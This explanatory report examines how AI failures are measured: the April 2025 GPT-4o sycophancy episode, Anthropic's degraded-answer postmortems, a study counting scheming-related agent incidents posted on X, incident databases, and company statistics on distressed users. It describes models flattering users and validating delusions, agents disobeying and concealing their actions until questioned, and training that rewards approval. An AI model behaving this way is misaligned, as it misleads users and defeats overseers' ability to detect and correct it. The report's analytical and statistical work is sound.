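On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

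OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with changes to memory and newer data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

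Before the release, offline evaluations, which test a model without live users, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing a small number of users who got the new version with other users, and those who got it seemed to like it. Only some of the expert testers, who spend hours talking with each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for it. OpenAI released the new version despite the testers' unease because the evaluation and A/B test results were favorable.

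The A/B test was weaker confirmation than it seemed because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which overlapped with the signal OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained to win approval will tend to pass such a test whether or not it deserves the approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers.

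*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how users soon began complaining in public. By the time OpenAI explained the withdrawal, the software developer Simon Willison had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it prominently, so publicity is unlikely to have prompted the first complaints, though it may have prompted some of those about FSD. Complaints became less independent once screenshots of absurd praise had spread.

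In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and thanked the people who had spoken up. It didn't mention the testers' doubts until its longer account on May 2. OpenAI also reported in the first account that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, which helps explain how the same population could both approve the update and force its withdrawal.

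Suppose that 60% of users prefer the new version and one in 10,000 dislikes it enough to complain publicly. A test on 100,000 people would include about ten of these complainers, and their ratings would barely affect the average. A release to 500 million would produce 50,000 complaints, even though nobody had changed their mind since the test.

The two signals also differ because a thumbs-up rates one answer, while most complaints were about a pattern that people saw across many answers, including other people's. For example, a user may think the praise for their business plan is deserved until they learn that the chatbot has praised everyone else's too.

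Even the complaints did not reliably show who was at risk. The DeepLearning.AI article cites a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and received encouragement. That user could see the answer was dangerous because they were only pretending. Someone with a real eating disorder might have found the same answer comforting and clicked thumbs-up.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to add an opt-in testing phase, and to block a launch over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is the least convincing measure because people can enjoy flattery for months. A sycophancy test doesn't depend on users' satisfaction, because it can check whether the model agrees with a user who is wrong.

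### Anthropic's two accounts of degraded answers

Thumbs-up ratings misled OpenAI about a change in the model's personality. At Anthropic, technical faults made answers worse for some people some of the time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers the faults from August and September 2025. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, covers three more, mainly in Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

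| Problem | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | From September 4 | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same person |
| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler fault | August 25, 2025 | September 4 and 12 | A prompt that worked once and then failed |
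| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | Less capable help with code |
| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | Lower coding quality |

The misrouting shows how misleading a single percentage can be. It began with 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Yet about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each request has the same independent chance p of misrouting, the share of users affected after n requests is:

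share of users affected = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.8% and each user makes 100 requests, 55% of users would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get only one or two. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky," so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. In the extreme case, eight users in 1,000 would get only misrouted answers and the other 992 would get none. The eight would insist online that Claude was broken, while the others could truthfully reply that it was working normally. The real pattern was somewhere between these two cases.

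The misrouting rate also depended on where people bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Customers of the two services could therefore have quite different experiences with the same model.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The effect would also have been too small to detect reliably. On a test of 1,000 tasks where a model normally succeeds 80% of the time, if misrouting hit eight tasks and ruined all of them, the score would fall by about 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error of 2.5 points. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where a routing fault would show up.

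Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't see the answers that had prompted a complaint. The complaints described different symptoms on different platforms, and in early August Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual ones. When negative reports jumped on August 29, the company didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status record, announced that the company had identified the causes.

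The 2026 episode was similar. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated internal experiments hid the deletion fault, and the faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews. Weeks of testing had also found no harm in the instruction to keep answers short, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

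Willison (2026) concluded that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems." Anthropic credited the users who had submitted feedback or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. Engineers could identify one of the three causes from a single repeatable failure, but not from a general impression that Claude had become worse. Programmers are unusually good at reporting repeatable failures because bad code often fails to run.

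Users who thought Claude Code had been deliberately weakened were partly right. Anthropic chose to lower the default reasoning effort to make the product faster, although its own tests had shown slightly less intelligent results. It explained the change inside the product and let users reverse it, but most kept the default. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, and its account is compatible with that claim.

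These accounts can't show how often waves of complaints are justified, because companies write postmortems when they find a fault. If users complain for a month and engineers find nothing, the company usually doesn't write one.

### Counting scheming from posts on X

Some researchers have tried to turn scattered user reports into a statistic. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collected public posts about AI systems that disobeyed or deceived their users. Many of the posts concerned agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or managing email. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that users or developers don't want, but the study counts "scheming-related" incidents, which also include disobedience without concealment.

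From October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026, the researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A fast, cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the strength of the evidence in the rest from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept posts that scored at least 5.

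| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts remaining after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold to 6 would leave 182. Raising it to 7 would leave 30. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluation organization METR, lists only 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Anyone quoting a total should therefore also give the definition used.

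To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.70). This is reassuring about typical posts, but 52 posts are far too few to measure rare false alarms. Even if Opus had made no errors on them, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of almost 6%. Wrongly accepting just one post in 1,000 would add about 183 false reports to the 895.

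However, false alarms probably don't explain the study's best-known result, a 4.9-fold rise in incidents from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and a constant false-alarm rate would have made the growth in incidents look smaller than it was. Chance isn't a good explanation either, since the 95% interval for the increase is about 3.8-fold to 6.4-fold if incidents are independent.

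The news site Common Dreams reported that chatbots were scheming "nearly five times as often as they did in October," which treats a count of reports as a rate. Plausible growth in the use of agents and in people's readiness to post about failures could explain the whole increase in reports. The scenarios behind this explanation use made-up figures for growth in use, and the 1.7-fold rise in screened posts as a proxy for growth in posting.

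| Growth in use of agents | Growth in the chance of posting | Implied change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.9 times as many |
| None | 1.7-fold | 2.9 times as many |
| 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.4 times as many |
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 4% fewer |

The study doesn't measure use. Use probably grew quickly, because OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, appeared in November 2025 and several more capable coding models followed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues name wider adoption as a possible cause and say their method can't reliably track changes in models' tendency to scheme.

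The 1.7-fold figure is also a rough guide to posting habits. It includes a lot of general discussion, so the habit of sharing agents' transcripts could have grown much faster. But real incidents prompt discussion too, so dividing by the full 1.7 could hide part of a real increase.

Publicity about one incident can also prompt people to post others they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The researchers merged repeated posts about the same event and checked 14 viral incidents by hand, which keeps repeated posts about a famous case from inflating the total but doesn't correct for this effect. The people posting may also have changed, just as Tesla's free trial brought in new drivers. A newcomer might give an agent vague instructions and broad access to files, then report the result as disobedience.

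Later counts make a simple upward trend harder to believe. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, the centre recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's 158. But July's average was 9.9 a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. If the method stayed the same, the count fell by about half and then recovered. New models could have caused this, but so could changes in what people on X were talking about.

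The posts are much better evidence that these failures happen at all. In the highest-scoring case, the agent's owner later published its instructions, which did not call for what it had done. Most posts lack that context. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting omits information needed to understand incidents involving agents, such as the user's prompts. Without that information, investigators can't easily tell a model that pursued a goal of its own from one that misunderstood the request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that limited ability may better explain several of the most damaging incidents they found.

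Public posts also don't show how much companies find in their own searches. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic episodes, some from tests meant to provoke misbehavior.

### Collections built from the news

News-based collections such as the AI Incident Database miss most failures of this kind. News outlets are less likely to report that an agent overwrote a programmer's files than to report a death or a celebrity deepfake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database contained only a small fraction of the incidents in their collection.

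The database is growing, though the count from X is growing far faster. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports just over sixty new entries for June and July 2025. The equivalent post a year later, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 for May through July. The monthly average rose from about 30 to 49, an increase of roughly 60%. Growth in AI use, press interest or the editors' working time could easily explain a rise of that size. Entries can also appear weeks or months after the event, so a month with many new entries didn't necessarily have many incidents.

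The total is even harder to interpret because the entries vary so widely. One recent case in the AI Incident Database concerns a police officer who used a license-plate reader to track a woman and her romantic partners. This is a serious abuse, but it doesn't show whether chatbots are becoming safer.

Changes in the mix of entries can also mislead. In a classification published by MIT, the share of incidents attributed to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Over much of that period, incidents involving generated images, video and voices grew to about half of the total. If 40 of 100 incidents involve a lack of capability one year and 40 of 200 do later, the share halves but the number of these incidents stays the same.

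The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, automates incident collection. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that detects events in a feed of more than 150,000 news articles a day. Automation makes collection faster but ties the count more closely to publicity. When newspapers covered the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study, which was itself a collection of incidents, the monitor recorded a new incident under the title *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026).

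### Failures that leave users satisfied

Users can notice stray Thai characters, missing files or a sudden change in tone because these conflict with something they already know. A subtle falsehood may not, so it is easier to miss. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar law usually can't tell that one clause in the answer is wrong, and if the explanation is fluent, they have little reason to check.

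A lack of complaints is therefore almost worthless as evidence that a chatbot's answers are true. Suppose that one false answer in 10,000 leads to a report (p = 0.0001). If a million answers (n = 1,000,000) produced no reports, the upper limit on the falsehood rate would be 3/(pn), or 3%, so the record would rule out only rates above that.

Users also have little reason to report harm to other people. Someone who gets a chatbot's help with a convincing scam has received what they wanted, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved, let alone which one. Reports of such harm have to come from victims, police, journalists or the company's own monitoring.

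Many of the concealment cases on X came to light because a user became suspicious and questioned the agent until it admitted what it had done. Users can't report concealment they don't notice, so the public count could fall as models became better at hiding their actions. The admissions aren't fully reliable either, because a model that tends to agree with its user may also agree with a false accusation.

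Drivers can judge failures better than chatbot users can. A person supervising FSD can usually see the red light or the oncoming car, and has a strong personal interest in avoiding a crash. Drivers do miss some faults, as the crashes in sun glare showed. But a near-crash is normally frightening, while flattery from a chatbot is pleasant, and the user's approval of it is part of the failure.

If a chatbot encourages someone to leave a job or stop taking a medicine, the harm may not appear for months, and the person may blame something else. An attribution window of a few seconds, like those used for crashes, would miss it. To find such cases, someone other than the user has to examine the conversations or follow what happens to people afterward.

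## AI companies' published rates of harmful conversations

Only the companies can search chatbot conversations for harm on a large scale. In October 2025, OpenAI published rates of users who seemed to be in distress, and in January 2026, Anthropic published rates of conversations that could have distorted a person's beliefs, values or actions. Both companies used software to search for something rare, and small errors in such a search can change the measured rate several-fold.

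### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking and unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and asked outside clinicians to review its definitions. It then estimated how often those signs appear. The percentages below come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025).

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance |
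|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| People, at 800 million weekly users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| People, at 1 billion weekly users | 700,000 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the weekly total of 800 million users that October, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the total at 900 million in February but gave no new rates. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported that it had passed one billion by September. The last row assumes that the rates have not changed since that October. The columns can't be added because some users show more than one kind of sign.

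OpenAI called conversations in which ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal ideation or psychosis "extremely rare." Critics cited in HT World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) replied that the figures still represented hundreds of thousands of people. Both descriptions are accurate because ChatGPT has so many users that even a very small percentage of them is a large number of people.

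Reporters also misread the categories. HT World included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07% figure, which covers only psychosis and mania. Windows Central described the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but someone with signs of mania may be using it for something else, such as writing a business plan.

### Users, messages and weeks

For psychosis or mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. The two rates are related by this formula:

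message rate = user rate × relative volume × share of their messages with signs

Relative volume is the average number of messages sent by a user who shows signs of psychosis or mania, divided by the average for all users. If the two averages are equal, about one in seven of these users' messages shows such signs. If these users send five times as many messages as the average user, the share is about one in 35. OpenAI hasn't published the relative volume, so outsiders can't tell whether the typical case is one odd remark or a week of delusional conversation.

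The formula doesn't work for the suicide figures because the user rate covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07% doesn't measure how many people have a crisis over a year. The annual figure for regular users would also be 0.07% if the same people appeared every week, but about 3.6% if each week's group were unrelated to the last. Fortune (2025) describes Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user with no history of mental illness who spiraled into paranoia for around three weeks. An episode of that length would be included in three or four weekly counts but only one annual count. Health surveys often ask about the past year, so comparing their results with OpenAI's weekly rate would make ChatGPT's users look healthier than they are.

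Message rates also fall when people use a chatbot more for other things. If everyone sent twice as many messages about recipes and spreadsheets, the share of messages about suicide would drop by almost half, even though the same number of people would be in danger. People's uses of ChatGPT change over time. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests.

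The best unit depends on the question. A weekly count of people shows how many may need help. The share of conversations with distressed people in which the chatbot answered badly is a better measure of the chatbot, just as illegal passes of school buses are better measured per stopped bus encountered than per mile driven.

### Rare conditions and false alarms

OpenAI says in a footnote that its system has to allow some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

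A detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate determine how far the observed rate is from the true one. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-cases it flags by mistake.

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

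Suppose a detector flags 0.07% of users and has a sensitivity of 80%. These are invented error rates, applied to 800 million users:

| False-positive rate | True rate | People with real signs | Share of flagged users with real signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.075% | 600,000 | 86% |
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 200,000 | 29% |
| 0.07% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

All three detectors wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of users without signs, yet the true number of users with signs could be 600,000, 200,000 or none. OpenAI's post gives neither the sensitivity nor the false-positive rate, so readers can't correct the 0.07% figure, which could be too high or too low.

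False alarms also accumulate when a company uses flagged messages to estimate the share of users affected. If a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and the company counts a user when any of their messages is flagged, someone who sends 50 messages a week has a 0.05% chance of being counted by mistake that week. Heavier users have a higher chance. If the detector flags 0.01% of all messages, nine in ten flags are correct, but if the company reports a weekly rate of 0.07% of users, most of those users could still have been counted by mistake.

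Measuring the false-positive rate directly takes a lot of work. By the rule of three, showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 users without signs and not one false alarm. It is much cheaper to have clinicians check a random sample of the flagged cases. With 1,000 of them, the share that is real would be known to within about three percentage points, and the true rate would be:

true rate = observed rate × share confirmed ÷ sensitivity

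Sensitivity remains the harder number, because the missed cases are scattered among hundreds of millions of users whom nobody flagged.

### OpenAI's claimed improvement

OpenAI published its rates in the same post where it said an October 2025 update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
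| Reduction in real use after the update | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Reduction judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test score, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

OpenAI compared the update only with its own older models, and the clinicians used a different older model from the one used in the automated tests. Tesla, by contrast, tried to compare its cars with other vehicles, though it chose a flattering baseline. OpenAI's figures can show progress, but they don't show whether ChatGPT responds better than a competitor or a crisis line.

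The reductions in real use are also published without a starting rate, so readers can't work out how many people still get unsatisfactory responses. If 10% of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania got one each week before the update, a 65% cut would leave about 20,000 people a week, compared with about 2,000 if the starting rate was 1%.

The automated tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) may exaggerate the improvement from the August version of the model to the October update, because OpenAI built these new tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a different 10% of cases. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the new one would look far better. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, but selecting cases this way can also distort the comparison between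 the two versions.

The clinicians' ratings avoid some of these problems. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. They would have agreed half the time by tossing coins, so the standard is partly a matter of opinion. Random disagreement usually hides a real difference between models rather than creating a false one, provided the clinicians didn't know which model had written each response. The post doesn't mention whether they knew.

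Outside evidence supports the direction of OpenAI's claim. In August 2026 Transluce, an AI evaluation organization, published a study that tested 77 model variants from eight developers in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated people in crisis. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. Changes in who uses a chatbot can't explain that drop, because Transluce could use the same simulated people with each model.

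Transluce designed many of its 157 simulated users as difficult edge cases, so the 36% figure does not estimate how often a model fails real people. Transluce could also test the older models only through developer access, without the safeguards that ChatGPT and similar apps may have added.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Anthropic's study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined exchanges between users and the chatbot. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next, so the study mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm.

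For beliefs, failing to correct a minor error is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion or fabricating information is severe. For values and actions, severity depends on how much the user leaves moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Asking whether to send one message is mild, while delegating decisions across many parts of life is severe.

The researchers drew 1,499,397 random conversations from Claude's consumer service between December 12 and 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233. The rates by severity come from Anthropic's summary of the study:

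| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Anthropic's severe rate for beliefs, 0.076% of conversations, can't be compared with OpenAI's rate for psychosis or mania, 0.07% of weekly users, even though the numbers are close. OpenAI's rate describes users' condition, while Anthropic's depends on what Claude said. A user with delusions whom Claude answered well would count under OpenAI's measure but not Anthropic's.

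The figures in the last column are probably too low, because the researchers looked for signs within a single conversation, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. A user who regrets the message a week later may never tell Claude.

The overall rates also depend on how much of Claude's use is programming. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot used mostly for companionship could have a much higher overall rate even if it answered every question exactly as Claude does.

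### How well Claude rated the conversations

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the three kinds of distortion and four related risk factors, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

The second figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because errors of one level can greatly change the count in a rare category. Moderate distortion of beliefs is about five times as common as severe. If Opus wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the cases it rated severe.

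The study's 95% intervals don't account for mistakes in Opus's ratings. The severe rate for beliefs is based on about 1,140 conversations, so chance would move it by only about 6%. A check on 50 conversations can't show how often Opus rates a harmless conversation as severe. The initial screening is a smaller source of error. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, which would make the published rates slightly too low.

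Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, but as with Waymo's papers, peer review doesn't verify the private data. The study is good evidence that these exchanges happen and are concentrated in personal subjects, but weaker evidence for the exact rate of severe cases.

### Conversations that users liked

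Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This fits the GPT-4o episode, in which a signal based on the same kind of rating contributed to an update that made the model more flattering.

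Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or made judgments that were not their own. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favorably, probably because people are less likely to regret a belief they still hold than a message they sent.

The ratings apply to whole conversations, so users may have liked Claude's warmth or detailed help rather than the distortion itself. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

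In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had no random sample from earlier months. The rise could therefore reflect a change in what people choose to rate. For example, if 300 of 10,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and better models cut complaints about basic mistakes from 4,000 to 1,000, the potentially disempowering share rises from 3% to 4.3% even though the number of such conversations stays at 300.

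The rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects can't be the whole explanation. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or newer models may have behaved worse. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes.

### Whether the chatbot caused the distress

OpenAI's rates can't show whether ChatGPT makes people psychotic or suicidal. Some people in any population of 800 million are in crisis in a given week, and some will mention it to a chatbot. People who feel isolated may also use ChatGPT more than others, so a higher rate than in the general population wouldn't prove that ChatGPT caused the difference. A lower rate wouldn't rule out harm either, because many users never mention their condition.

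Anthropic's study comes closer to measuring the chatbot's contribution because it includes Claude's replies. In some severe cases, Claude answered claims of surveillance and conspiracy with words such as "CONFIRMED." But the user may have held the belief before the conversation, and might have kept it whatever Claude replied.

A full record of one person's conversations can show whether a delusion grew after the chatbot encouraged it, but not how often that happens. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied all of Brooks's chats, according to Fortune.

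The best evidence would come from randomly assigning similar users to different versions of a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a lasting benefit to well-being. But trials of ordinary size can't detect rare harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of a harm from 0.07% to 0.14%, a trial would need about 34,000 people in each group. Few academic researchers could recruit that many, but OpenAI could measure such harms in its A/B tests.

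### What outsiders can check

These are the questions a careful reader would ask of a crash rate:

| | OpenAI's rates | Anthropic's study |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the event? | OpenAI, with outside clinicians reviewing | Researchers at Anthropic and outside |
| What is the prevalence compared with? | Nothing | Other subjects, and rated conversations over time |
| Can outsiders repeat the measurement? | No, the post doesn't include the detector | Only on other conversations, using the published instructions |
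| Has the company committed to repeating it? | No schedule in the post | No schedule in the study |

Anthropic published the instructions it gave Claude, which is valuable because another company could apply them to its own users. Windows Central's writer knew of no earlier disclosure like OpenAI's from an AI company of that size. Other large developers have at least allowed outside testing. Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how its chatbot app differs from the version developers use. However, Transluce's data on real mental-health conversations came only from OpenAI and Anthropic.

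Simulations let outsiders compare companies without seeing private chats. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models differed by 38.6 percentage points in how well they avoided undesirable behavior, but by only 15.9 points in how often they behaved helpfully. In 83.3% of the cases that human experts reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the automated judge.

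A simulation estimates how often a model responds badly to a certain kind of person. Estimating how many people are harmed also requires knowing how many such people use the model and what happens to them afterward. Only the companies can readily count those users.

### Demands for access and the companies' replies

Journalist Laura Reiley says her daughter, who died in February 2025, discussed her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, which helped edit her suicide note. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Reiley has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safeguards with clinicians, which does not address her request for access.

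When a ChatGPT user has died, the outcome is known, whereas the published rates don't include outcomes. But researchers would also need conversations from similar users who survived. Without them, researchers could show what ChatGPT said before a death but not whether its answers had raised the risk.

The companies' main objection is privacy. Sharma and colleagues say privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, so they couldn't follow a person over time. OpenAI says the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health involve private information that needs sensitive handling in court. Privacy is a good reason not to publish transcripts, and to require strict conditions or a family's consent before researchers see them, but it is a poor reason to withhold totals. OpenAI has already released two years of figures on what people use ChatGPT for, and Transluce has published an anonymized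 dataset on mental-health use of ChatGPT and Claude.

The companies also say that measurement is difficult, but this objection applies more to helping every user at risk than to publishing statistics, because a rate needs only a random sample with known error rates. OpenAI describes these conversations as hard to detect because they are so rare, and reading them all is impractical. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages.

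OpenAI also warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones because its methods will change. It could solve this by running the old and new detectors on the same week of conversations. If the old detector gave 0.07% and the new one 0.10%, a later reading of 0.12% from the new detector would be a rise of 20%, not 71%. Anthropic could likewise calculate its rates every month and keep only the totals after deleting the conversations.

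Both companies can stop publishing if the numbers get worse, and a single set of figures can't show whether they would. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. The same month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a separate report, which found that warnings meant for parents had not reached them. A fixed schedule for publishing figures on both usage and failed alerts would make it harder for a company to release only favorable results.

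## Mandatory incident reporting for frontier AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to measure in their users' conversations and what to publish. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have limited that choice by requiring developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to the government. These laws resemble NHTSA's General Order for cars, but the state laws cover only much more serious or unusual events. According to California officials, an AI break-in widely publicized in the summer of 2026 did not have to be reported.

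### The rules and their status

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The EU's rules come from its AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice that adds detail.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
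| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
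| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | Anonymized annual summary from 2027 | Anonymized annual summary from 2028 | No duty to publish |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
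| Measure of use | None | None | None |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also differ in when the reporting period starts. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company can argue that it has not started because the company is still investigating. In New York it also starts once the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) highlights this difference.

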